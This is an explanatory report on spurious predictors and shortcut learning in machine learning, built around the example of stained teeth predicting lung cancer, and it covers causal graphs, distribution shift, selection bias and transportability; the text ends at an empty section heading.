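# Spurious predictors in machine learning and why they fail in new populations

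## Discoloured teeth and lung cancer: the example and the basic terms

Machine learning fits a model to recorded cases so that the model can predict an outcome in new ones. The model takes in facts about each case, called features, and returns a guess or a probability. A feature doesn't have to cause the outcome to be used in the model. A *spurious predictor* is a feature that is associated with the outcome but does not cause it, and the association may not hold in another population. A *population* is the group of people or cases that the data come from, also called a "domain" or "environment" in technical papers.

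Tobacco smoke stains teeth and causes lung cancer. People with stained teeth therefore get lung cancer more often than people with white teeth, at least where smoking is a common cause of the stains. In such populations, a model without smoking data can use tooth colour to identify people at higher risk, but whitening their teeth would not prevent cancer.

*Smoking and tooth discolouration* (Alkhatib, Holt and Bedi, 2005) reports a national survey in which interviewers showed UK adults photographs of teeth and asked them to pick the one closest to their own. Of the 3,215 people who answered, 828 were regular smokers. Moderate or severe discolouration was more common among smokers (27.2%) than non-smokers (15.8%), but it was a weak sign of smoking. Of the 602 people who had it, only 225 (37%) smoked, compared with 26% of everyone surveyed.

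The survey's respondents judged their own teeth, and smokers who expect stains may be more likely to notice them. The survey asked about regular smoking, so former smokers presumably counted as non-smokers, although their cancer risk differs from that of people who never smoked. It did not record cancers. Tobacco is also only one cause of staining. Alkhatib and colleagues suspect that much of the mild discolouration, which was no more common in smokers, was dental fluorosis, a discolouration caused by excess fluoride in early childhood. They attribute the worse stains to tobacco partly because the UK has little fluoride in its water, which is not true of every population. Live Science's *Why Do Teeth Turn Yellow?* also lists medication and inadequate brushing as causes.

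### The causal graph

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. The graph for this example has three nodes. One arrow runs from smoking to stained teeth and another from smoking to lung cancer, and no arrow joins teeth and cancer in either direction:

stained teeth ← smoking → lung cancer

Smoking is a *confounder* here, meaning a common cause of two variables. It makes discoloured teeth and lung cancer associated even though neither causes the other. Smoking is also a *causal feature*, meaning that it influences the outcome, lung cancer. Epidemiologists usually give this example with hands instead of teeth. Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim (2021), in *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, draw the same three nodes with yellow fingernails. In machine learning, "confounder" can also mean the misleading feature itself. *Reproducibility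 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the word this way for features such as a watermark on an image, and in that usage the teeth would be the confounder.

If the graph is right, tooth colour should carry no further information about lung cancer among people with the same smoking history. No study of teeth seems to have tested exactly this, but John, Louis and colleagues (2015) ran a similar test in *Tobacco Stained Fingers and Its Association with Death and Hospital Admission*. They followed 73 Swiss hospital patients with tar-stained fingers and 70 without, all of them smokers, for a median of 5.5 years. The stained group died at 1.6 times the rate of the others. After adjustment for age, sex, amount smoked, cancer, alcohol and diabetes, the ratio was 0.8, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.4, so the stain no longer had any detectable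 link with death. The study was small and counted deaths from any cause. The stain still predicted readmission to hospital after adjustment, perhaps because of something the researchers had not measured; they mention frailty.

Leaving an arrow out of the graph is a claim about the world, and it can be hard to defend. For example, smoking promotes both gum disease and lung cancer, which might explain why the two occur together without an arrow from one to the other. Liu, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *The association between periodontal disease and lung cancer*, report meta-analyses in which people with gum disease had 1.24 to 1.71 times the lung cancer rate of others after adjustment. In one meta-analysis, the ratio among people who had never smoked was 1.00. *Periodontal disease and cancer* reports similar ratios from the Health Professionals Follow-Up Study, a long-running American cohort,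 of 1.36 overall and 0.96 among never-smokers. Liu and colleagues nonetheless lean towards an independent effect, and describe how mouth bacteria might reach the lungs and inflame them. The never-smoker results fit better with a graph that has no arrow between the two diseases, but the interval around 0.96 runs from 0.46 to 1.98, which is too wide to rule out a real effect. It is not yet clear whether treating gum disease would prevent lung cancer.

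### Predicting here, predicting elsewhere, and intervening

People often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether tooth colour predicts lung cancer in this population, whether it will predict lung cancer in another one, and whether changing the colour would change anyone's risk.

Prediction within one population needs only an association, and a non-causal predictor is perfectly legitimate for it. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* describes the goal of prediction as finding who has or will have an outcome "irrespective of causality". Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, point out that predictors may be cheap, easily measured surrogates for causes. A dentist who has no smoking records and wants to know which patients to refer for a lung check could do worse than look at their teeth. (Asking whether they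 smoke would be better.)

Changing the outcome is another matter, and there is a notation for the difference. P(cancer | stained) is the probability of cancer among people whose teeth happen to be stained. P(cancer | do(stained)) is the probability of cancer if somebody stained everyone's teeth. On the three-node graph the two work out as follows:

P(cancer | stained) = P(cancer | smoker) × P(smoker | stained) + P(cancer | non-smoker) × P(non-smoker | stained)

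P(cancer | do(stained)) = P(cancer | smoker) × P(smoker) + P(cancer | non-smoker) × P(non-smoker)

Both lines use the same cancer risks for smokers and non-smokers but weight them differently. Based on the UK survey, a person with at least moderate staining has a 37% chance of being a smoker, so the first line gives smokers' risk a weight of 0.37. Painting teeth brown doesn't change who smokes, so in the second line the weight is 0.26, the share of smokers in the whole sample, and the result is the overall cancer rate. Whitening everyone's teeth gives the same figure.

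Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a barometer. A low reading is associated with rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain. They write that the probability of rain after such a push should be zero. This must be a slip, because a rule in their own paper implies that the push leaves the probability of rain unchanged.

Mistaking a predictor for a cause can be expensive. High-density lipoprotein, the "good" cholesterol, long predicted lower rates of heart disease, so drug companies developed and tested a class of drugs, the CETP inhibitors, to raise it. Schooling and Jones count the class as a failure and the cholesterol as a predictor that is not a cause. The mistake is not rare. In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) reviewed 180 observational studies from leading medical journals. In 14 of the 47 studies that aimed at prediction,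 researchers treated predictors as causes, often by suggesting that patients change them. Ramspek and colleagues illustrate the error with a model in which taking medication predicts death, though patients who stopped their medication because of the model would not live longer.

According to Schooling and Jones, the basic reason prediction may fail in another population is that the correlation between the predictor and the true causes may be different there. Tooth colour predicts lung cancer only because it is correlated with smoking, so it predicts less well where people's teeth are stained for other reasons.

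### Training a model and moving it

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), because it minimises the average error on the training data. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, has the usual formula. Training looks for the settings θ that make

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

as small as possible, where x_i holds the features of case i, y_i is its true outcome, f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. The formula has no term for the reason why a feature predicts. If tooth colour lowers the average penalty, training has a motive force towards using it and none against.

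A *shortcut* is a spurious predictor that a trained model relies on in place of the signal its developers intended. Suppose developers want a model that finds tumours in chest scans, and every patient's file also includes a photograph of the face. If the trained model relies on the colour of the teeth in the photograph and largely ignores the lungs, it has taken a shortcut. A dentist who deliberately uses tooth colour as a rough sign of risk also relies on a spurious predictor, but it isn't a shortcut, because tooth colour is the signal the dentist meant to use.

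*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. The paper demonstrates this with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use position. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training data alone could not show which of these rules the researchers wanted.

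A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Not every shift harms a model that predicts lung cancer from tooth colour. A new clinic may see more patients with stained teeth, while the proportion of patients with cancer at each tooth colour stays the same. In a *concept shift*, the same feature values imply a different probability of the outcome. If the clinic is in a region where fluoride in the water stains most people's teeth and few people smoke, brown teeth indicate a lower risk there than in the training data, and the model will raise false alarms.

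Developers can look for this by *external validation*, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. The usual score in medicine is the *AUC*, the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the UK survey, with smoking as the outcome instead of cancer, ranking people by whether their staining is at least moderate gives an AUC of about 0.56, counting ties as half, so tooth colour alone is a poor detector even of smoking.

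High average accuracy can also hide a shortcut's failures in particular subgroups. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy in the subgroup where the model does worst, often the one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If tooth colour agrees with the diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 imaginary patients, a model that uses only tooth colour is right 90% of the time, but wrong about every patient who has white teeth and lung cancer. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern in real models, where average accuracy may be high while performance on certain subgroups is unacceptably poor.

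### Chance correlations and the meanings of "spurious"

Stained teeth differ from a coincidental predictor because they do predict cancer in the population the patients come from. Imagine 20 patients and 1,000 yes-or-no facts about them that have nothing to do with cancer, each as random as a coin toss. About 21 of those facts will match the diagnosis in 15 or more of the 20 patients by luck alone. A model that uses them does well on those patients but fails on the next 20 from the same waiting room. Geirhos and colleagues call such features overfitting features and distinguish them from shortcuts, which still work on fresh data from the same source. Testing more patients from the same population will therefore reveal a coincidence but only confirm that stained teeth predict cancer.

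Two variables can have a very stable association even when neither causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon governs both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict one from the other quite well, even though changing the tide would not make the night brighter.

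In statistics, according to Bell and Wang, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a common cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 (4%) explained the word in causal terms. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it does not generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%) or is one a human would not use (18%). A paper could fall under several of these criteria. The same correlation can be spurious by some of them and not by others. Tooth colour, for example, is irrelevant to the state of the lungs and generalises badly to a region with fluoride in the water, but an observant doctor might well notice it, so it is not spurious by the human criterion.

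Formal definitions disagree too. *UNMASK* calls an attribute spurious if it changes the probability of the label, which would include smoking itself. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) defines a spurious feature as a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the function the model should learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a feature is spurious if it adds information beyond the core feature during training but adds none when the model is used. Under this last definition, whether tooth colour is spurious depends on the model's other inputs. If the core feature is a full smoking history, tooth colour on the three-node graph adds no information even in training, so it is not spurious.

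This report uses "spurious" in a causal sense. A spurious feature is associated with the outcome in the population that supplied the data but does not cause it, and the association need not hold in another population. Some non-causal associations do hold elsewhere, as in the tides example. The definition does not specify which other populations matter, and Bell and Wang find that researchers throughout the literature rarely do so either. Every association would fail in some imaginable population, so a claim that a predictor will fail has to name the population where it is expected to fail.

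## Why the association changes from one population to another

Stained teeth are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. A feature can also be associated with an outcome it does not cause because of how people enter the data set, because the feature is an effect of the outcome, or because it records what doctors did. These associations depend on different conditions, so a change that makes one kind of predictor fail may not affect another.

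### A common cause

Let t be a person's tooth colour and s their smoking status. The laws of probability always allow us to split the risk of cancer by smoking status:

P(cancer | t) = Σ_s P(cancer | s, t) × P(s | t)

The sum runs over smokers and non-smokers. The next step needs an assumption, which the three-node graph supplies: among people with the same smoking status, tooth colour carries no further information about cancer. Then P(cancer | s, t) equals P(cancer | s), and

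P(cancer | t) = Σ_s P(cancer | s) × P(s | t)

Bayes' rule gives the last term:

P(s | t) = P(t | s) × P(s) / P(t)

The risk for someone with stained teeth therefore depends on how often smokers and non-smokers get cancer, on how common smoking is, and on how often each group has stained teeth. Only the first of these has anything to do with lungs. The formula also implies that the gap in risk between people with and without stained teeth is a product of two differences:

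[P(cancer | smoker) − P(cancer | non-smoker)] × [P(smoker | stained) − P(smoker | unstained)]

If either bracket shrinks to zero, tooth colour stops predicting cancer.

For real numbers, the UK survey by Alkhatib and colleagues supplies the second bracket. Of the people with moderate or severe staining, 37% smoked; of the other 2,613, 23% did. The cancer risks have to come from another source. The 45 and Up Study follows more than 250,000 people in the Australian state of New South Wales, and the institute that runs it has published lifetime risks in a news item, Sax Institute's *Cancer risk increases with every cigarette, even for light smokers*. Lung cancer develops in 14% of current smokers and 1% of people who never smoked. With these figures, the risk is 5.9% for people with stained teeth and 4.0% for everyone else. (This treats all the survey's non-smokers as people who never smoked,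 which understates the risk of those who had quit.)

*Capacity of the 45 and Up Study to mobilise evidence-based improvements* (Weber, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) reports that daily smoking among Australians aged 14 and over fell from 16.6% in 2007 to 11% in 2019. To show the effect of rarer smoking, the table applies those shares to the same formula, keeping the UK staining rates and the Australian cancer risks. Its last two rows return to the UK share of smokers and change the staining rates instead.

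| Population | Smokers | Stained teeth among smokers / non-smokers | Cancer risk, stained | Cancer risk, unstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK survey | 26% | 27% / 16% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Smoking as in Australia, 2007 | 16.6% | 27% / 16% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Smoking as in Australia, 2019 | 11% | 27% / 16% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Fluoride stains added | 26% | 73% / 69% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Staining equally common in both groups | 26% | equal | 4.3% | 4.3% |

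When the share of smokers falls from 26% to 11%, the cancer risk of people with stained teeth drops from 5.9% to 3.3%, even though tobacco still stains teeth and harms lungs as much as before. A model built on the UK figures would predict nearly twice the true risk for people with stained teeth in the new population. It would still rank people by risk just as well, because those with stained teeth remain about one and a half times as likely to get cancer as other people. The AUC is 0.53 in both populations, so an external validation that reported only the AUC would miss the overestimate.

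Fluoride weakens the link between smoking and stained teeth without changing the number of smokers. García-Escobar, Valdivia-Gandur and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate and Severe Dental Fluorosis in the Rural Population of Anantapur, India*, examined people in 13 rural communities who drank untreated groundwater containing an average of 1.7 parts of fluoride per million. Of the 785 people in the analysis, aged 10 to 60, 94.6% had some fluorosis and 62.8% had a moderate or severe form. Their teeth can easily be mistaken for a smoker's. *Impact of Dental Fluorosis, Socioeconomic Status and Self-Perception in Adolescents* describes the stains as ranging from yellow to chocolate-brown. *Association of Dietary Calcium Intake with Dental, Skeletal and Non-Skeletal Fluorosis* reports brown mottling and overall yellowing in serious cases in the Ethiopian Rift Valley, where over 85% of residents have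 had too much fluoride.

If fluoride stains 62.8% of both smokers and non-smokers, and the rest get other stains at the UK rates, the gap in cancer risk narrows from 1.9 percentage points to 0.5 (fourth row of the table). If the same share of each group has stained teeth, perhaps because fluorosis hides tobacco stains, the gap is zero (last row). We don't know how close Anantapur comes to either row. García-Escobar and colleagues examined people who came for dental care, not a random sample. They excluded anyone whose tobacco or betel stains interfered with the examination, and did not report fluorosis separately for smokers.

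The formula assumes that tooth colour carries no further information about risk once s is known. This may not hold if s records only whether a person smokes, because smokers differ in how much they smoke. According to the Sax Institute, the lifetime risk rises to 26% for people who smoke more than 35 cigarettes a day, and Alkhatib and colleagues note that the severity of tobacco stains depends partly on how long and how often a person smokes. Stained teeth may therefore identify the heavier smokers. If the risk is 20% for smokers with stained teeth and 11.8% for other smokers, which keeps their average at 14%, the UK figures become 8.1% for people with stained teeth and 3.5% for everyone else. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one the formula gave. The assumption holds only if s is close to a full smoking history.

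### A population with published probabilities

The true probabilities can be fully known only in an artificial population. *LUCAS and LUCAP are lung cancer toy datasets* describes one with twelve yes-or-no variables, including smoking, yellow fingers, a genetic factor, allergy, coughing and lung cancer. It gives the causal graph and every probability needed to generate the data. The numbers are invented, and smoking and lung cancer are unrealistically common (76% and 74%), so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

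In LUCAS, 95% of smokers and 23% of non-smokers have yellow fingers. Lung cancer depends on smoking and the genetic factor. Averaged over the genetic factor, the probability of cancer is 0.86 for smokers and 0.33 for non-smokers. Among people with yellow fingers 93% smoke, so their probability of cancer is

0.93 × 0.86 + 0.07 × 0.33 = 0.83

Only 16% of people without yellow fingers smoke, and the same calculation gives 0.42 for this group. Finger colour looks like an excellent predictor, nearly as good as smoking.

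If someone painted or scrubbed everyone's fingers according to a coin toss, the groups with and without yellow fingers would both contain 76% smokers, and the probability of cancer would be 0.74 in each. The probability of cancer would still be 0.86 for smokers and 0.33 for non-smokers, because the coin toss does not affect who smokes. A model that relied on smoking would predict as well as before, while the predictions of a model that relied on finger colour would be no better than guesses.

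### Selection into the sample

Two things that are unrelated in a population can be strongly associated in a data set if both affect who gets into it:

stained teeth → in the data set ← lung cancer

In a hypothetical town, tooth colour and lung cancer are unrelated. Of its 1,000 residents, 200 have stained teeth, 50 have lung cancer and 10 have both, so the cancer rate is 5% whatever colour the teeth are. Researchers pool the records of a cancer clinic with those of a dental clinic that treats stains, which gives them a data set of the 240 people with cancer, stained teeth or both. The cancer rate among the 200 with stained teeth is still 5%. The other 40 have white teeth and are in the data only because they have cancer, so white teeth always indicate cancer in this data set.

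The association is weaker if the researchers also recruit some of the 760 residents who have neither condition. If they add a tenth of them, 40 of the 116 people with white teeth have cancer, or 34%. That is still seven times the rate among people with stained teeth, even though the two rates are equal in the town as a whole.

Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate it with two fair coins. The coins are tossed independently, but they become dependent once a witness reports that at least one came up tails. If the first coin is heads, the second must be tails, whereas if the first is tails, the second can be either.

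In LUCAS, allergy and lung cancer are independent, but both cause coughing. In the whole population, the probability of cancer is 0.74 with or without an allergy. Among people who cough, it is 0.81 for those with an allergy and 0.94 for those without. An allergy can explain the cough, which makes cancer less likely. A model trained on the records of a cough clinic would therefore learn to associate allergy with a lower risk of cancer. That association would hold for new patients at the clinic but not for the general population.

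An association of this kind lasts as long as people are selected into the data in the same way. It stops holding when the clinic changes its referral rules, or when someone uses the model on people who didn't go through the same selection, even if nobody's habits or biology change.

### Effects of the outcome

Many medical features are consequences of the disease that doctors want to detect. In LUCAS, for example, the probability of cancer is 0.89 for people who cough and 0.39 for people who don't, and a causal arrow runs directly from cancer to coughing. Coughing is still a spurious predictor by the definition used here, because suppressing it would not cure anyone, though many doctors would find "spurious" an odd word for a symptom.

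Several changes can alter what a cough indicates. Suppose nobody in LUCAS smoked. Cancer would become rarer, and the probability of cancer given a cough would fall from 0.89 to 0.58, even though cancer still caused coughing in the same way. As before, 84% of people with cancer and 30% of people without it would cough. A doctor who learned that the overall rate of cancer had dropped to 0.33 could use these two figures in Bayes' rule to get 0.58 without collecting new data on coughs. This correction fails if the change affects coughing directly, for example through a new cough medicine or an epidemic of another respiratory disease.

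An effect of the outcome may well be the best predictor in the original population, so methods that choose features by accuracy will tend to pick it. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, describe an example with three blood measurements in mice. The first affects the second, the second affects the third, and the task is to predict the second. The link from the first measurement is noisy and the link to the third is tight, so in untreated mice the third predicts much better. The mice then receive a drug that acts directly on the first and third measurements. The relation between the first and second stays the same, but the relation between the second and third changes, and predictions from the third can be wrong by any amount. More data from untreated mice would not help, because the estimate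 was already accurate for them.

The relation between a disease and its signs can also change because the two share a cause. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, consider the diagnosis of a thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The thickening alters the recording, and body mass index (BMI) affects both. If a hospital serves heavier patients than the one that supplied the training data, the probability of disease given the recording changes. Blaas and colleagues prove that the probability of disease given both the recording and BMI stays the same if only the distribution of BMI has changed.

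Their simulation shows how much harm the omission can do. In it, a high reading indicated illness in one type of patient and a low reading indicated illness in the other. The second type made up 40% of the source population. When that share passed 80%, a predictor that used only the reading did worse than guessing, while one that also used the patient's type performed about as well as the best possible predictor at every share. In another version, the reading depended mostly on the disease and leaving out the type made almost no difference, so an unstable relation does not always do practical harm.

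Whether to add BMI or age to a model, however, depends on the direction of causation. If such a variable has no effect on the disease and is only correlated with it through something else, including it can make the model less stable, as Blaas and colleagues also found in simulation.

### Records of testing and treatment

Health records also include actions people took because they suspected a disease, such as ordering a scan. Weber and colleagues report that many participants in the 45 and Up Study visited an emergency department in the three months before their lung cancer diagnosis. For 14% of patients, it was the only contact with health services before diagnosis that the researchers could find. A model with access to such records could reasonably use an emergency visit to predict lung cancer. But whether someone with early lung cancer goes to an emergency department depends partly on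 whether they could see another doctor sooner, so the association may weaken if a region improves its ordinary clinics.

Screening would have a larger effect. By 2022, when Weber and colleagues wrote, an advisory committee had recommended that Australia offer regular low-dose CT scans to people at high risk of lung cancer, mainly those with a history of heavy smoking. Without such a programme, a chest scan in a patient's file usually means a doctor was worried about that patient. Suppose a hospital scans 100 patients a year because of their symptoms and finds 20 cancers. A patient with a scan on file then has a 20% chance of having cancer. The hospital then begins screening, scans another 900 people who have no symptoms, and finds 18 more cancers. The chance for a patient with a scan on file falls to 3.8%. The disease, the scanner and the patients with symptoms are the same as before, but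 most scans are now ordered for screening.

Records of care are harder to interpret when the care itself affects the outcome. Weber and colleagues cite two large randomised trials in which screening reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20% to 24%. In a model that predicts death from lung cancer, a scan can indicate both higher risk, because it suggests that a doctor suspected cancer, and lower risk, because it may lead to treatment in time. Which effect dominates depends on how many scans are for screening, which is an administrative decision.

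### When a causal relation holds

A model that uses only causes of the outcome often relies on a steadier relation than the associations above. But that relation stays the same across populations only if the model includes all the direct causes of the outcome, the mechanism that produces the outcome does not change, and nobody selects people into the data according to the outcome.

An indirect cause can stop predicting an outcome in a new population. In LUCAS, anxiety is an indirect cause of lung cancer because anxious people are more likely to smoke. The probability of cancer is 0.80 for anxious people and 0.62 for others. If a law or a shortage made smoking independent of anxiety, that difference would vanish, although smoking would still cause cancer. In one of the LUCAS test sets, every variable except cancer is set from outside, and only the direct causes, smoking and the genetic factor,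 still predict cancer.

When a model leaves out one direct cause of the target, the association between the target and another direct cause can change from one population to another. In LUCAS, 16% of people carry the genetic factor. Smoking raises the probability of cancer from 0.23 to 0.84 in people without the factor and from 0.87 to 0.99 in people with it. A model that has only smoking as an input predicts the averages, 0.33 for non-smokers and 0.86 for smokers. In a population where everyone carried the factor, the correct probabilities would be 0.87 and 0.99, so smoking would add only 0.12. A model with both inputs would need no correction.

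*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives a less artificial example. Obesity generally predicts heart disease, but a model that learned this from the general population may do poorly in a drug rehabilitation centre full of former smokers, because smokers are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that differs between the two populations, the probability of heart disease given both obesity and smoking is the same in both, but the probability given obesity alone is not. The model may do poorly even though doctors generally regard obesity as a real cause of heart disease.

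The mechanism may also differ. Weber and colleagues point out that smoking patterns and cigarettes vary markedly between generations and populations, so "smoker" may not describe the same exposure in two data sets. *External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models Combining Epidemiological Predictors* reports on a cohort in Guangzhou, China, followed for about 20 years. Lung cancer developed in 327 of 5,826 people who had ever smoked (5.6%) and 392 of 24,578 who never had (1.6%). The ratio of these risks is 3.5, compared with 14 for the Australian lifetime risks. The comparison is rough, since the Chinese group includes people who had quit and the follow-up does not cover a lifetime, but it would be rash to apply the Australian figures to Guangzhou unchanged.

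*Analysis of Lung Cancer Incidence in Non-Hispanic Black and White Americans* allows a closer comparison, because it uses a mathematical model of how cancers develop to hold smoking history constant. For people who start at age 20 and smoke 20 or 40 cigarettes a day, the model gives Black smokers a higher incidence than White smokers at every age. Among people who have never smoked, incidence is also higher in Black people than in White people. This could mean that the mechanism differs between the groups, or that a cause missing from the model is more common in one of them. The distinction depends partly on which variables the model includes, since an apparent difference in mechanism may come from an omitted cause that a larger model would include. Magliacane and colleagues remark that the assumption of an unchanged mechanism gets weaker, and so easier to accept, as researchers measure more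 of the relevant variables.

The assumption sometimes has good scientific grounds. Magliacane and colleagues mention experiments in which biologists disable one gene and measure the activity of many others. As far as biologists know, disabling a gene directly affects only that gene's activity, so the mechanisms behind the other genes should stay the same, and predictions about them are reasonable. A prediction about the disabled gene would not be, because the experiment has replaced the mechanism that the prediction depends on.

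The remaining threat is selection on the outcome, which researchers can introduce for convenience. Suppose they build a training set with equal numbers of lung cancer patients and healthy people, drawn from a population with the UK share of smokers and the Australian risks. In the training set, 78% of smokers and 18% of non-smokers have cancer, compared with 14% and 1% in the population. Selecting on an effect of the outcome, such as coughing, also changes the association. Among people who cough in LUCAS, the probability of cancer is 0.95 for smokers and 0.58 for non-smokers, compared with 0.86 and 0.33 in the whole population. Smoking is a direct cause of cancer in all of these data sets, but its association with cancer differs in each.

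### Selection diagrams and transportability

These conditions all concern where two populations differ, and a causal graph for a single population has no place to record that. Pearl and Bareinboim add one. Their *selection diagram* is a causal graph with extra nodes, drawn as squares and labelled S. An arrow from a square to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable may differ between the two populations. Where there is no square, the researcher is claiming that the mechanism is the same. (Despite the name, the squares do not stand for the way people enter a sample; Pearl and Bareinboim treat that as a separate problem.)

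They use the diagrams to study *transportability*, by which they mean a licence to take a causal effect from an experiment in one population and apply it in another, where only observation is possible. Their main example is a trial of some treatment x in Los Angeles, whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If age is the only thing that differs, the effect in each age group should be the same in both cities, and the right procedure is to reweight the groups:

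P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks quantities for New York. Suppose the treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. In Los Angeles, where each group makes up half the population, it helps 20% of people overall. If 80% of New Yorkers are in the older group, it helps 26% of people there.

Suppose instead that nobody recorded age, and z is a score for language skill. The score has no effect on the treatment or the outcome, but it is associated with both because it depends on age. As before, the benefit in Los Angeles is 10% in one skill group and 30% in the other, with half the people in each, and New York has 80% of its people in the second group. If that is because New Yorkers are older, reweighting is still right, and the average benefit in New York is 26%. But if the two cities have the same ages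 and New Yorkers simply acquire language skills at a different age, the difference in scores is irrelevant, and the average benefit is 20%. In the diagram, the square points to age in the first case and to language skill in the second.

A further example from Pearl and Bareinboim concerns features that lie between a treatment and its outcome. If a long trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies will look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the distribution of cholesterol will change as a result. The success of a predictor can thus create the new population in which it needs to be tested again. When the only difference is in how cholesterol z responds to the original drug x, and no unmeasured factor affects both taking the drug and cholesterol, the formula is

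P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

The effects at each level of cholesterol come from the old trial, and the new population needs only an observational study of how cholesterol varies with use of the drug. The formula depends on the diagram, and some diagrams have none. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure that decides whether a formula exists for a given diagram and, if one does, derives it.

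Pearl and Bareinboim note that the same approach can carry findings from one observational study to another, which is what the teeth calculation did. It took cancer risks from Australia and staining from the UK and combined them:

P*(cancer | t) = Σ_s P(cancer | s) × P*(s | t)

The first term comes from Australian data and the second, marked with an asterisk, from UK data. The diagram behind this formula can include a square pointing to smoking, since the British may smoke more or less than Australians, and one pointing to stained teeth, since British water may contain more or less fluoride. It cannot include a square pointing to lung cancer, so the 5.9% would be wrong if British cigarettes were more dangerous than Australian ones or British air were dirtier.

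If a square points to smoking or to teeth, P(cancer | t) can differ between populations, but P(cancer | smoker) stays the same. Assuming again that smoking is equally dangerous in Anantapur, a researcher would need a local survey of teeth and smoking to adapt the tooth-colour model, but would not have to wait decades for cancers to appear.

### Why one population is not enough

All of this depends on where the squares are placed, which data from the original population cannot determine. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, every pattern of treatment, outcome and z that could arise if z were language skill could also arise if z were age, but the two interpretations require different formulas. A larger sample from Los Angeles would estimate the pattern more precisely but would not show which interpretation is correct. Even comparing the scores in Los Angeles and New York would not settle the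 question if nobody had measured age.

Measuring more variables helps with part of the problem. A study that recorded people's teeth, detailed smoking histories and cancers could test the three-node graph. It would not reveal facts about other populations, such as that people elsewhere drink water with ten times as much fluoride, or that smoking was about to become rarer. Data from several populations can at least show which relations have varied so far, and some algorithms search for relations that have not.

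LUCAS illustrates this limit with one training set and three test sets. The first test set has the same distribution as the training data. In the second, an outside agent has set smoking, yellow fingers, fatigue and attention disorder, and in the third, the agent has set every variable except lung cancer. Coughing helps predict lung cancer in the first two test sets but not in the third, and yellow fingers help only in the first. Someone who knows the causal graph and which variables the agent has set can easily work out which features to drop, but the training data alone give no grounds for choosing between the three cases, because the same training data come with all three.

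## Why training favours shortcuts

Ordinary training rewards a model for using a spurious predictor whenever the data omit the causes of the outcome or record them badly. Even the best possible model for that population then uses the spurious predictor.

### Missing and badly measured causes

Given the cancer risks and staining rates in the previous section, a model without smoking records has a lower average error if it uses tooth staining to predict cancer risk than if it assigns everyone the same risk.

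A smoking record doesn't solve the problem if it is unreliable. Suppose a clinic asks 10,000 patients whether they smoke. As in the UK survey, 2,600 of them do, but a fifth of the smokers deny it, and they are as likely to have stained teeth as the smokers who admit it. The 7,920 people on file as non-smokers then include 520 smokers:

| On file as non-smokers | Actual smokers | Actual non-smokers | Expected cancers | Risk |
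|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained teeth | 141 | 1,169 | 31 | 2.4% |
| Unstained teeth | 379 | 6,231 | 115 | 1.7% |

The best prediction for these patients is 2.4% or 1.7%, depending on tooth colour. A model that ignored tooth colour would have to predict 1.9% for both groups, which is too low for one and too high for the other. If every patient told the truth, the gap between the two risks would disappear and tooth colour would not improve the prediction. Training on more patients would not remove the gap, because 2.4% and 1.7% are the correct risks for this clinic.

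A spurious feature can dominate a predictor when measurements of the label are noisy. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) simulates cases with 100 very noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of a spurious attribute, which agrees with the label in 90% of the training data. These settings imply that an ideal predictor using only the label measurements would be right 84% of the time for every combination of label and attribute. One using all 200 measurements would be right 93% of the time on average, but only 46% of the time when the attribute disagrees with the label. Ordinary training favours the second predictor because it optimises average performance.

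### A lung cancer model from 2026

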